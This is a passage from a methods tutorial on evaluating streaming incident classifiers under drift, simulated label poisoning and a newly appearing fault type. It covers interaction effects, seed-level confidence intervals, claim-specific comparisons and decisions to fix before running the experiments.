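Each condition must mean the same thing whether the others are on or off. The attacker therefore labels time-outs as storage faults, which is false in every condition. Reporting the old meanings of the error codes would not work, because those labels would be correct in runs where the meanings are not swapped. The attack must also overlap with the other events, so it falsifies the labels of 250 time-outs from record 3,501 onward and another 250 from record 7,001 onward. When the new incident type, certificate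 faults, is off, the simulator replaces those faults with older types and leaves all other records unchanged.

Suppose the resetting learner has these average accuracies over records 4,001 to 6,000:

| | No poison | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Drift | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Drift alone costs 0.04 and poison alone costs 0.03. If the losses simply added up, the two together would cost 0.07 and leave an accuracy of 0.83. The actual loss is 0.13, so the interaction is

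$$0.13-0.04-0.03=0.06 .$$

Nearly half the loss therefore does not appear in the separate tests. One possible cause is that the swap triggers a rebuild while most of the recent time-outs carry false labels. The rebuild discards the learner's older examples, which would outweigh those labels if there were no drift.

The evaluator calculates the interaction separately for each seed and then averages the 20 results. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.04 across seeds and a correlation of 0.9 between the four conditions, the 95% interval is 0.06 ± 0.012. Without correlation, the margin would be ± 0.037. An interaction combines four scores instead of two, so with equal variances and correlations, estimating it as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many seeds.

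The new incident type first appears at record 7,000, so runs with and without it that share a seed are identical before that point. Each pair therefore counts as one independent result in this calculation, which still has only 20 seeds.

A negative interaction can also be misleading. If a learner gets every time-out wrong after the swap, false labels on time-outs cannot lower its accuracy on them further. Its combined loss may then be smaller than the sum of the separate losses, even though it has no defence against poison. Evaluations should therefore report the accuracies for all four conditions with the interaction.

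### Which comparison supports which claim?

Each claim about a learner needs its own comparison within the same seeds:

| Claim | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| It recovers from real change | Drift only and no events | Lost accuracy and share of runs that recover by record 7,000 |
| It resists false labels | Poison only and no events | Extra errors, especially on time-outs |
| It copes with a new type | New type only and no events | Recall on certificate faults and recall lost on older types |
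| Poison makes recovery harder | All four combinations of drift and poison | Interaction |
| Poison makes the new type harder to learn | New type with poison and new type only | Difference in recall on certificate faults |
| An added defence is worthwhile | The plain learner and the learner with the defence, in all eight conditions | Errors prevented and errors caused |

The last comparison should list the results for the eight conditions separately, so that readers can weight them by the risks they face. Averaging them would mean assuming a 50% chance of an attack, which is far too high for many services.

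None of these comparisons tests the identification problem directly, because time-outs don't get the label "storage" after the real swap. The evaluator can add a condition in which the attacker imitates the swap exactly, starting at record 4,000. Until about record 6,500, when the attacker has used all 500 false labels, the delivered labels match those in the drift-only runs and only the audited labels differ. A learner that ignores the audits must therefore behave identically in both conditions during this period, and any difference points to a programming error. The evaluator reports how often each learner accepts the false swap and how often it rejects the real one. This condition adds 4 × 20 = 80 runs.

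### What to fix before the runs

The evaluator should decide the following before seeing any results:

- the learners' settings, chosen on other streams
- the trusted signal, including its delay and error rate
- the attacker's rule, budget and timing
- the records over which to calculate each score
- the main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter
- the number of seeds and the treatment of failed runs.

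Choosing the main comparison is especially important in a factorial experiment. Three conditions produce seven effects per learner (three single effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction), or 28 for four learners. If the evaluator tests all 28 without correcting for multiple comparisons, at least one false positive is likely.

The study by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues is a useful example to follow. They generated each stream from its seed before any learner ran, so every method received identical records, and they used separate random-number generators for the data, the training samples and the checks. They treated each seed as one observation and set 0.5 percentage points as the smallest difference that mattered. An audit found that identical records could still appear in both training and test data, so they repeated the main experiments with all copies of a record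 kept in the same role, such as training or testing. On one collection, the benefit of larger training samples fell from 1.00 to 0.38 points, but the repeat also used new seeds, so the duplicates may not explain the whole difference.

A rule fixed in advance can also prove unsuitable. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues would conclude that extra training data had eliminated the harm from needless model replacements only if, among other conditions, few replacements were followed by lower accuracy. But when a new model is about as good as the old one, chance alone makes roughly half of the replacements look worse. The result therefore failed this criterion even though the average harm had disappeared. They kept the original verdict and explained the flaw in the rule.
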